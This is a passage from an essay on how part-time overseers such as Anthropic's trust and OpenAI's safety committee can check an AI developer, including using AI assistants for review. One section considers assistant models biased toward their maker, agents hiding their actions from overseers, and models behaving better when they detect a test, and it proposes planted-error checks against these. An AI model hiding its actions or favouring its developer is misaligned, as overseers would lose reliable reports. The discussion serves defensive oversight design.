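| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
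| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Class A shares were trading by November 20. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The buyers can't outvote the founders and have no vote on the trust's directors. An investor who wanted faster releases could complain or sell, but couldn't buy enough shares to take over the board.

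The trust's majority is therefore mainly a check on the founders. Before the offering, the board had seven seats, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei held two, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi to a third. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth was empty on October 7, 2026.

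That vacancy left the trust without a working majority. Its four directors could have outvoted the other three, but the remaining three could only tie with them, and the company's charter let the chief executive break ties. The trust's directors couldn't have stopped the chief executive from releasing a model if the other two directors had agreed to it. The prospectus doesn't rule out a repeat, because it defines the trust's majority as a share of authorized seats, including empty ones.

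A vacancy also makes it riskier for the trustees to dismiss a director. If they had removed one of their three directors in early October without a replacement ready, the other directors would have outnumbered theirs three to two. The trustees' main power depends on finding directors in advance, which takes time.

### From a worry to a decision

Suppose the trustees learn that managers plan to release a model next week, and they think the safety tests were inadequate. They can ask the managers to wait. If that fails, they can try to persuade the directors, who can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. If the directors disagree, the trustees can replace them, but the new directors will need time to study the tests before they vote, and the model may be in use by then.

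In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the trust would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Notice gives the trustees a chance to object, and directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen. But neither this right nor the right to elect directors lets the trustees veto a model's release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, makes the trust sound more powerful, describing it as an opaque body that can stop company decisions.

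The two layers have one clear advantage over a single committee, because directors can't easily get comfortable with management if somebody else is watching them and can replace them. At Boeing, only shareholders had that job, and they knew less than the directors did.

The disadvantage is that information can get lost twice. Suppose managers tell the outside directors about four in five serious problems, and the directors pass on four in five of those. The trustees then hear about 64 percent. If safety staff also tell the trustees directly about half of all serious problems, whether or not the managers and directors pass them on, the figure rises to 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a direct line to staff could be more useful to the trustees than another briefing from the board.

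The directors the trust appoints are also short of time. If they work the 242 hours a year that directors of American public companies average, three of them would work a total of 726 hours and four would work 968. Narasimhan has to do this while running another large company. A trustee who relies on these directors for information gets their summary of what managers told them.

### What the trustees are asked to judge

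Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers, described the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees could request information from the company, but the company could withhold some of it. That right helps only if the trustees know what to ask about, and even a good question can get a misleading answer, as happened when Meta's Oversight Board asked about cross-check.

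Anthropic's trustees can respond more strongly than the Oversight Board could. If managers refuse a reasonable request, the trustees can ask the directors to order the managers to comply, and can replace directors who won't give that order. After a refusal, the trustees at least know where to look. A misleading answer is more dangerous because it gives them no reason to use their power.

The company's rules on catastrophic risk require it to give the trustees some information without being asked. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who ran the policy, decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether to go ahead with it. Before proceeding, they had to send the board and the trust their decision, the report on the model's capabilities, and any feedback from inside and outside the company. Changes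 to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust about them.

The trustees were therefore well placed to see the evidence, but managers made the decision. Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan in 2024. Kaplan and Dario Amodei are co-founders, and so belong to the group that now holds 50.1 percent of the general votes. The officer also received anonymous reports from employees who thought the company was breaking the policy, though complaints about the officer had a separate route to the board. A warning at Anthropic would therefore usually have reached a senior manager first.

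Anthropic has since revised the policy, which now uses risk reports to describe the dangers of the company's models and the protections against them. Trustees who only receive a report can skim it and ask about anything odd, but if they must approve it, they and the directors each need their own view of whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If five trustees and four directors each read a 200-page report at two minutes a page, the reading alone takes a combined 60 hours.

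They could use those hours better if each read the summary, which might take half an hour, and then studied one section along with the test results behind it. The nine would still have about 55 hours for the closer reading. This would work only if the trustees and directors chose the sections themselves and some of them could recognize a badly designed test.

The trustees also comment on broader questions. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company's progress toward five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, strengthening democracy and global stability, and having everyone share in AI's benefits. Anthropic's assessment takes up twelve pages, and the trust's closing commentary takes up two. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

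Having the trustees comment in public is useful because they put their reputations behind what they write. But the company chose the goals and wrote the assessment they comment on. Ortutay's experts made a related criticism of the share offering, that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. The Oversight Board has its own staff to check Meta's claims. A few analysts could do the same for Anthropic's trustees by picking some claims from each year's report and asking for the evidence.

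### The trustees and their turnover

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors. This makes them more independent than the trustees of the Oversight Board's trust, whom Meta appoints and can sometimes tell to resign. The table lists nine people who have served and the main post each held when they joined.

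| Trustee | Joined | Main post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Chief executive, Evidence Action |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Chief executive, RAND Corporation |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder, Alignment Research Center |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US |
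| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution |
| Chris Stubbs | October 2026 | Astrophysicist, Harvard University |

Most of the trustees ran another organization when they joined. Cuéllar had also been a justice of California's supreme court (Anthropic, 2026), and Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs, appointed days before the share filing, is the only natural scientist among the four who joined after 2023, according to the backgrounds given by Anthropic and by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

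Two of the founding trustees, Matheny and Christiano, didn't stay long. Matheny left within months because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on LessWrong, described the two as the trust's AI safety experts. It reported that the trust hadn't replaced either of them by the end of May 2024, and raised the concern that nobody with similar knowledge would take their place.

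Such departures are hard to avoid. The people who best understand the risks of advanced AI tend to work for developers, for governments that test the developers' models, or for organizations that advise either. The trust needs people with that knowledge but without those ties, and there aren't many. Christiano, for example, now has ties to both OpenAI and the US government.

Trustees serve one-year terms. They can serve more than one, and Shah, the chair from the start, still held the post when Fontaine joined two years later. But anyone who leaves takes some knowledge along, and the successor has to acquire it again. If a trustee gives h hours a year for T years and needs L hours to learn the subject, the share of the trustee's time that goes to learning is

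L / (hT).

Suppose a trustee works 175 hours a year, like the median outside director in New Zealand, and needs 100 hours to learn how Anthropic tests its models and what the results mean. A trustee who leaves after one year will have spent 57 percent of their hours learning. The share falls to 29 percent for a trustee who stays two years and 14 percent for one who stays four.

This makes long service look better than it is, because AI changes quickly. If each later year takes another 40 hours to keep up, the share for a four-year trustee rises from 14 to 31 percent. Experience still helps, but less than it would in a hospital, where an ethics consultant can use much of what they learned ten years ago. A trustee who has seen several releases can also notice that a test from last time is missing, while a newcomer has only the report that managers provide. The formula leaves out this advantage,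 which is harder to count.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees supports this, but how serious the criticism is depends on the trust's job. Someone who has run a central bank in a crisis or sat on a supreme court may be good at picking directors and at telling when a chief executive is evading a question. If trustees must approve risk reports, they need to understand the tests or have independent advice from people who do.

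### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and provided for amendments. Most would need the trustees' agreement. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under what the company called "failsafe" provisions. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power.

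For three years outsiders couldn't read the trust agreement, so they couldn't tell how well the trust was protected from Anthropic's stockholders. The 2024 critic feared that it might not be very well protected. An Anthropic lawyer partly addressed this fear by saying publicly that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so couldn't contribute to a supermajority. As late as October 7, 2026, loops could only infer from the charter that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the agreement.

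Those accounts are now out of date on one point, because anyone can read the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed both as exhibits to its registration statement, though the company blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts.

The filing also changed who critics worry about. Big outside investors matter less than critics feared in 2024. But Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. So the people whose work the trustees are supposed to check can overrule them.

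Giving employees a say could work for or against safety. Many of them know more about the models than any trustee, and they might refuse to help founders who wanted to remove a check for bad reasons. But OpenAI's employees helped overturn their board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, and Anthropic's employees stand to lose money if the trust holds back a valuable model. Employees who join a competitor lose their voting stock, even if they quit in protest, so they can no longer vote to protect the trust.

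The founders' control could end before the trust's. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power, it reported, has no end date but can be amended. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If that happens, the trustees will have more power over the company while still holding other jobs.

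### The trust as a backstop

Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have enough reason to test future models for catastrophic risks when they could be first to market instead. In 2023 it wrote that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought public benefit and profit seldom conflict. On this view, trustees need to choose good directors and be willing to replace them in an emergency. They can do that without following the company's daily work, so a few hundred hours a year may be enough.

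Choosing directors is a reasonable job for trustees with little time. Choosing four takes far fewer hours than reviewing a year's safety tests, and a good director keeps working when the trustees are not. Having this one task also keeps the trustees from spreading their attention too thinly, as busy IRBs did.

But trustees who serve as a backstop still have to know when to act, and a crisis at an AI developer may not be obvious from outside. The dangerous decision could look like an ordinary one, such as shortening a test or giving an AI system more freedom inside the company. Like a hospital ethics committee that gets three calls a year, trustees who stay out of daily work depend on someone else to notice a problem and tell them.

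Critics also doubt that the trustees would act even if they knew. The trust's directors in October 2026 had long careers in business, and a director chosen for experience in running large companies may be inclined to trust a successful chief executive. The Israeli board minutes suggest that such trust would be normal. But experienced executives may also be harder to intimidate than the three outside directors who dismissed Altman, and better at planning for what follows a dismissal.

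The trust's record can't settle this, because a body meant for emergencies may rightly do nothing visible for years. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. The share offering made some of those costs easier to see. According to Rijo, Google can tie part of its financing to Anthropic's revenue, so a long delay to a profitable model could cost the company both revenue and financing. But Zinner reports that only $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained after the offering, which is small beside the $117 billion that Anthropic raised.

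Competition is probably a stronger pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. If the trustees concluded that this work had become too dangerous, they would have to ask directors to slow the project that managers think the company's future depends on. The managers would know far more about the project than the trustees, and would have an honest reason to disagree.

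## AI assistants for part-time reviewers

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees could review more material with an AI assistant, a system that reads, summarizes, checks or flags material for an overseer. A language model can read a 200-page risk report in minutes. How much this helps depends on the job the overseers give the assistant, because different jobs save different kinds of attention.

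### Four jobs for an assistant

At two minutes a page, a member would need more than 13 hours to read a 400-page file but only eight minutes to read an assistant's four-page summary. But the summary won't include anything that managers left out of the file, and a member who reads only the summary will also miss whatever the assistant left out.

An AI assistant can do the routine part of a review by checking a submission against a list of criteria. For example, it could list which of the Common Rule's criteria an application to an institutional review board (IRB) fails to address, which would leave the board's members more time to judge the risks. This method finds only the kinds of problem that the criteria cover.

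An AI assistant can search every item for anomalies, so overseers don't need to sample. When one item in 1,000 was bad, the five overseers had a 2 percent chance of finding it by reading 20. An assistant that reads all 1,000 and recognizes half of all defects has a 50 percent chance. Somebody must still investigate the items it flags, so the time saved depends on how many are false alarms.

The Israeli boards considered only one option in 99 percent of decisions, and part-time directors rarely have time to work out a second. An AI assistant can save directors preparation time by drafting alternatives, objections and questions that challenge management's case before the meeting, but a director still has to raise them.

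### Feedback for conference reviewers

The largest trials of such assistants have involved volunteers who review papers for AI conferences. Like members of grant panels, these reviewers are experts who have other jobs and too many submissions to review. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting, 61 percent more than the year before.

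*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at that conference. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews were eligible for AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 could post private comments on it. The comments pointed out vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. The assistant thus checked the reviews, rather than the papers, against criteria.

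Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback from the system, compared with 9.4 percent of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. The first figure excludes 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already well written, so the comparison slightly overstates the system's effect. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4 percent, still more than double the control group's.

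Two AI researchers then compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. The cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of the feedback, so the result applies only to people who take most of the advice. Most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing.

The trial measured changes to the reviews and opinions about them. It didn't count errors caught in the papers or measure whether the feedback saved reviewers time, and revising a review presumably took some. The assistant seldom pointed out that a reviewer had misunderstood a paper, because its designers required it to prove the mistake with a quotation. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers whose reviews were eligible for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The assistant got some busy experts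 to write more clearly, but there is no evidence that the conference became better at rejecting bad papers.

### An AI review for every paper

A second conference let an assistant review the papers themselves. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. The organizers added a clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

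The system examined, in separate steps, how the paper framed its problem, how it presented the work, whether its experiments were adequate, whether its mathematics and methods were correct, and how much the work mattered. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for related research. It then wrote a review, criticized the draft and revised it. It did not score the paper or replace any human reviewer.

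The system finished all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. British grant reviewers took five hours per application, and at that rate one more human review of each paper would have taken about 115,000 hours. But these figures don't measure whether the system saved the reviewers any time.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members on average rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found a concern that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are the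 opinions of people who chose to answer. Authors liked the AI reviews most, and they may value thorough advice more than a correct decision.

Biswas and colleagues measured how many errors the review system caught, using papers from the previous year's conference. A language model inserted a single error into a copy of a paper, the system reviewed the copy, and another model judged whether the review had identified the error. The researchers did this for 783 errors and compared the full system with a model that received only one instruction to review the paper.

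| Where the planted error was | Errors planted | Found with one instruction | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance of the work | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system found one and a half times as many errors as the single instruction did, so an overseer who pastes a report into a chatbot and asks for problems will probably miss many that a more careful set-up would find. Even the full system missed more than a third of the errors, and its final review left out some that it had found. The step that examined significance identified 53 percent of the errors of that kind, but the final review mentioned only 45 percent. Overseers who read only an assistant's final summary could miss such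 warnings, so they should also be able to see its working notes.

No human reviewers took the test, so the 64 percent can't be compared directly with human performance. Errors written by a language model may also be easier for language models to find than the mistakes people make. The detection rates don't count false alarms. The system ran in 2025, though, and newer models would probably do better.

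### Research ethics review

The evidence for IRBs is much thinner. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o, could extract basic facts from Japanese research documents. Each model received detailed instructions and attempted every task ten times. Both correctly extracted the study's design and its risks and benefits every time. GPT-4o gave a fully accurate account of the study's aims and background in eight of ten attempts, and GPT-4 did so in three.

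One assessor judged the answers, and the researchers didn't compare them with a human board's work. The test measured accuracy in reading, not speed or the ability to spot an unsafe study. Small mistakes could still matter. Some answers shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", dropping the letters that distinguish a near-copy of a cancer drug from the original.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten attempts, but with ordinary ones it listed between three and eight, including better quality of life and lower costs. A board that compares risks with benefits could decide differently depending on which list it saw.

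A more useful trial would test the assistant on what boards tend to miss. Researchers could give an assistant the 104 applications that Lidz and colleagues studied, count how many of the neglected topics it raised, and ask experts how many of its other objections were mistaken. Hospital ethics committees could run a similar trial by having an assistant search patient records for serious conflicts that nobody has reported and an ethicist check a sample of them.

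### Company boards

Directors have adopted AI quickly but informally. Between June and September 2024, researchers from the business school INSEAD spoke with more than 50 chairs, vice chairs and committee heads at companies including Nestlé and Shell. Some used AI for personal tasks, but very few used it in their board work, according to Board Agenda's *How forward thinking boards are using AI* (2025). By November 2026, boards were using it to summarize papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) reported that September that nearly half of public companies had not formally allowed AI in board work.

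INSEAD and the Wharton School also ran an experiment with simulated boards, in which six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots discussed the same business case with the same agenda. Human experts and AI systems then rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts and the chair's performance. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) reports that the AI board did better on almost everything. Assessors criticized the human boards for circling around options and making little use of the papers they had received beforehand. The AI board cited figures from those papers and reconciled discrepancies between them. It did worse on the informal and personal side of governance.

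This experiment measured opinion, with no correct answer to check the decisions against, and it included only one AI board. Assessors may also have been impressed by clear, well-organized speech, which language models produce whether or not they are right. AI assessors could favor the kinds of arguments the AI board produces, although the human experts also rated the board highly. The finding about preparation is more convincing because it fits what we know about part-time directors' hours.

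All seven boards also worked from the same prepared material, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI board would notice that management had withheld something, which is the hardest part of a director's job. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the researchers' article, concludes that AI boards won't replace human ones but can already help them rehearse discussions, test options and find blind spots.

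*When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes the use of AI in a series of executive meetings that researchers joined at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool sneakers with revenue of $85 million. According to Hayadan's summary, *What happened when artificial intelligence was added to board meetings?*, the AI's contributions led to better decisions but slowed the discussion, and the managers came to trust it more. These managers worked at the company full-time, so they could recognize a foolish suggestion about it more easily than outside directors could.

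The other account comes from Hutcheson, a speaker quoted in Institute of Directors New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote*, and concerns a board that let an AI system observe its discussions. The system measured who spoke, how often anyone challenged a proposal and how quickly the board agreed, and the directors saw the results after each meeting. Within four meetings, the two most talkative members' share of the speaking time fell from nearly two-thirds to well under half, and Hutcheson said that "the dissent finally moved into the room." The board sent back two recommendations it might otherwise have approved, asking for more evidence, and took about twice as long to agree on contested items.

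One speaker's story about one board is weak evidence, and directors may behave differently for a while when someone is measuring them. But the story suggests that an assistant can help with directors' reluctance to challenge colleagues as well as with their reading. Help with challenging colleagues takes up meeting time, and a board that meets a few times a year may have to take that time from other business.

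### Wrong advice and fading skills

Part-time overseers have a strong reason to accept an assistant's answer, because checking it takes the time they were trying to save. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

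Radiologists read such images for a living, so they have a better chance of noticing a mistake than a former central banker or lawyer who reads an AI summary of a safety test. Boards may not be choosing members who could notice. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of American public companies, 27 percent rated specialized expertise as very important in a new director, while 81 percent gave that rating to fitting in with the board's culture.

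Skills may also fade when people rely on an assistant. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths 28.4 percent of the time before the centers introduced the tool and 22.4 percent of the time afterward. The study compared two periods, not randomly chosen groups, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Overseers who let an assistant do all their close reading could lose practice in the same way.

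Most of the evidence on this for reviewers and directors is opinion. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried about misleading reviews and a long-term decline in reviewing skill. In Shein (2025), *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’*, researchers who had interviewed board chairs warn against automating tasks such as writing agendas, because the chair needs to do the thinking behind them. An agenda determines what a board pays attention to, so it is a poor choice for automation even if drafting one takes hours.

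People can also trust an assistant too little. At AAAI, only 14 percent of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. In a study described by Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, several language models, 346 managers and three investors predicted which new technology projects would raise the most money from the public. Teams that combined people and AI did no better than the best model alone, and the people's involvement may even have made the forecasts worse, according to NYU Stern. Fundraising totals soon show who was right, but an overseer who approves a dangerous model may not find out until it is too late, and so has less opportunity to learn when to trust the assistant.

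As a simple precaution, members could write down their own concerns before they see the assistant's. Each member could also read one randomly chosen section of the original document in full and compare it with the summary. Staff could sometimes insert a false statement into a summary to see whether anyone objects. Committees would need to agree to this in advance, and staff would have to correct the statement before a vote.

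### More papers than moderators can screen

AI also helps the people whose work others must review. arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before formal publication, relies on volunteers to screen submissions. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. If screening takes five minutes per submission, the volunteers' work grew from about 1,700 hours in September 2024 to 3,400 in September 2026.

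On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. It described the limit as a stopgap while it improved its tools and procedures. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers. This could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

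Submissions to arXiv still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If everyone kept to the limit, at least 21,000 people must have submitted papers. Like NIH's limit on grant applications, arXiv's limit doesn't stop the number of people who submit from growing.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science it publishes to its volunteers' hours. Even rejected papers count toward an author's limit of two, so a researcher who works quickly and well may have to wait. Cohen (2026) explains that SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators.

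Company overseers could face the same growth in material. Managers with AI can write longer reports and prepare more proposals with little effort. They can also use AI to prepare for overseers' questions. Private Company Director's *AI: A Partner in the Boardroom?* mentions a chief executive who uses it to predict what directors will ask. Rehearsed answers may be more informative, but they may also discourage follow-up questions.

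An assistant reduces reviewers' work only if it passes Simon's test, which is that it takes in more information than it puts out. The AAAI reviews partly failed this test, since some respondents complained that the reviews were too long and created extra work. A committee could limit the assistant to two pages and five questions per release, with the evidence for each question available to anyone who wants it. The committee could also refuse to vote on a proposal until managers cut it to a reasonable length.

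### Records, secrecy and control

Some advocates expect AI to reduce the information gap between boards and managers. Jørgensen, who works for the board-software company Board Intelligence, argues that AI expands what directors can analyze and question. Stanislav Shekshnia, one of the leaders of the INSEAD experiment, told Stern that AI can digest the unwieldy packs of papers that directors receive. But summarizing those packs can't supply information that was never in them. Boeing's board papers, for example, did not include the early warnings about the 737 MAX.

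An assistant for overseers of an AI developer therefore needs the company's underlying records, including the full list of models it uses or releases, the results of every safety test (even abandoned ones), incident reports, and all exceptions to safety rules. Many useful searches would be simple. For instance, an assistant could have matched OpenAI's releases against the approvals of its Deployment Safety Board and found that GPT-4 Turbo had no approval. It could also compare two releases and report which tests the company had dropped or made easier.

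IMD's *Three ways artificial intelligence is transforming boards* argues for giving directors live company data as well as management's summaries. But managers also decide what a live display shows. Overseers can test whether the records are complete by checking whether they include something the overseers know about independently, such as a published release or an incident that an employee described. Even with complete access, a search can't find a decision that nobody wrote down.

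Such records contain trade secrets, security weaknesses, users' data and employees' complaints. Fukataki and colleagues considered it inappropriate to put confidential research documents into cloud-based AI services, and an AI developer's files are at least as sensitive. Low, a professor at NTU, a university in Singapore, warns that directors who quietly use public chatbots risk leaking company information, and recommends that companies give all directors the same secure AI tools (NTU, 2026).

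Company-supplied tools protect secrets from outsiders, but they can also let managers monitor and influence the overseers. If managers can see the questions, they learn what worries the committee and perhaps which employee raised the concern. If they write the tool's instructions or choose which records it searches, they can steer its answers without changing any documents. The problem would be greater if the AI had a vote. Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system as a voting director in October 2025, and anyone able to change its instructions could influence how it votes.

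The overseers could instead run their assistant on computers inside the developer's secure facilities and have their own staff control it. A few technically trained employees could write the instructions, keep the logs and decide when to change models. The developer could monitor the connection to make sure no files leave, without reading the questions. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a right to the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but Anthropic's trustees might have to negotiate for them.

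Lawyers may also object to AI tools that record board meetings. Megan Pantelides of Board Intelligence told Stern that if AI records everything directors say, investors could use the recordings in a lawsuit. Directors who fear this may speak less openly or not use the tool. An assistant that searches the company's records before a meeting avoids much of the problem, because it doesn't need to listen to the discussion.

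### When the overseen company makes the model

The most capable assistants run on models from the companies that need overseeing. OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's pilot of AI reviews. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, had suggested the pilot and helped arrange the donation. This is a reasonable way to pay for reviews of scientific papers, but it would be more awkward if Kolter's committee relied on an OpenAI model to check OpenAI's safety tests.

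A developer could train or instruct its model to go easy on the company, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Bias could also be unintentional, because a model may overlook the same flaws as a closely related model it is checking if the two learned from similar data. Christiano is concerned about AI agents that hide what they are doing. Worse, such an agent might also hide it from an overseer who uses it as an assistant. The developer also controls access, so it could withdraw a model or replace it with a different version during an investigation.

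Overseers could use a competitor's model, which is less likely to favor the company. But no developer wants to send its secrets to a rival, and the rival might benefit if its model found too many faults. It would be safer to run the rival's model on computers that neither company controls, if the rival agreed. Overseers could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without asking permission. It may find fewer problems than the best private models, but the difference may not matter for simple jobs such as matching two lists.

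Using several models costs little, judging by the price of less than $1 per paper at AAAI, but the benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. The AAAI system missed 36 percent of the planted errors. If a second system had the same miss rate but its misses were independent of the first's, both would miss only 13 percent. But if half of the first system's misses were errors that no current model can recognize, both would miss 22 percent, and adding a third system would lower the figure only to 19 percent. Models from different developers may share such weaknesses because they learn from much of the same text.

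A committee's staff could measure this overlap by giving several models the same old safety reports and checking which known problems each one misses. They could adapt the design of *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their method in advance and compared how models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and xAI judged whether flaws in medical trials could have biased the results.

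Planted errors would work for this too, and they can also test for favoritism. Staff could put the same flaw into two otherwise identical reports, one about the assistant's maker and one about a competitor. If the assistant catches the flaw less often in reports about its maker, the committee shouldn't rely on it. Detecting a small bias would take many pairs. Even a single detection rate is hard to estimate precisely, since an assistant that finds 64 of 100 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 54 to 73 percent.

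The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a test that ran on the wrong version of a model or a failed result missing from the final table. Someone with technical knowledge has to write them, keep them secret from the developer and put them only into copies of the records, so that no engineer acts on a false result. A capable model might still recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Staff also cannot plant a kind of problem that nobody has thought of, so people would still have to read some of the original records.

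## A worked estimate for an AI developer

The first example involved five overseers and an imaginary organization of 2,000 employees. Anthropic's published figures allow the same calculation for a real AI developer. Suppose five overseers each work 300 hours a year, for an attention budget of 1,500 hours. The 300 hours is an assumption, because neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee publishes its members' hours. It is fairly generous, since directors of American public companies average 242 hours a year.

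Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If each works 1,800 hours a year, that is 9.54 million hours of work, or 6,360 for each of the five overseers' 1,500 hours. At the end of 2024 the company had about 940 employees, and the same oversight hours would have given a ratio of 1,128 to one.

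Many employees have jobs that a safety overseer can ignore, such as sales. If only a third of all employees build, test or secure models, the ratio falls to 2,120. The overseers still can't follow all that work, so it is more useful to compare their hours with the number of decisions they have to judge.

### A year of decisions

Most releases come with a system card, in which the developer reports tests of a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic published at least ten in the first nine months of 2026. Its own list includes cards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and those for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 followed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9, followed by cards for Sonnet 5 on June 30, Opus 5 on July 24, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and Opus 5.5 later in September. Each Fable and Mythos pair counts once because it is one model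 with two levels of safeguards. Ten cards in nine months is about 13 a year.

The card for Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog (Don't Worry About the Vase). The next Fable card has more than 200, according to the blog's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The table below assumes an average of 250 pages, which may be too high for smaller models, and a reading speed of two minutes a page. Every amount in the table except the number of cards is an assumption.

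| Work | Amount in a year | Hours for each member |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | 13, of 250 pages each | 108 |
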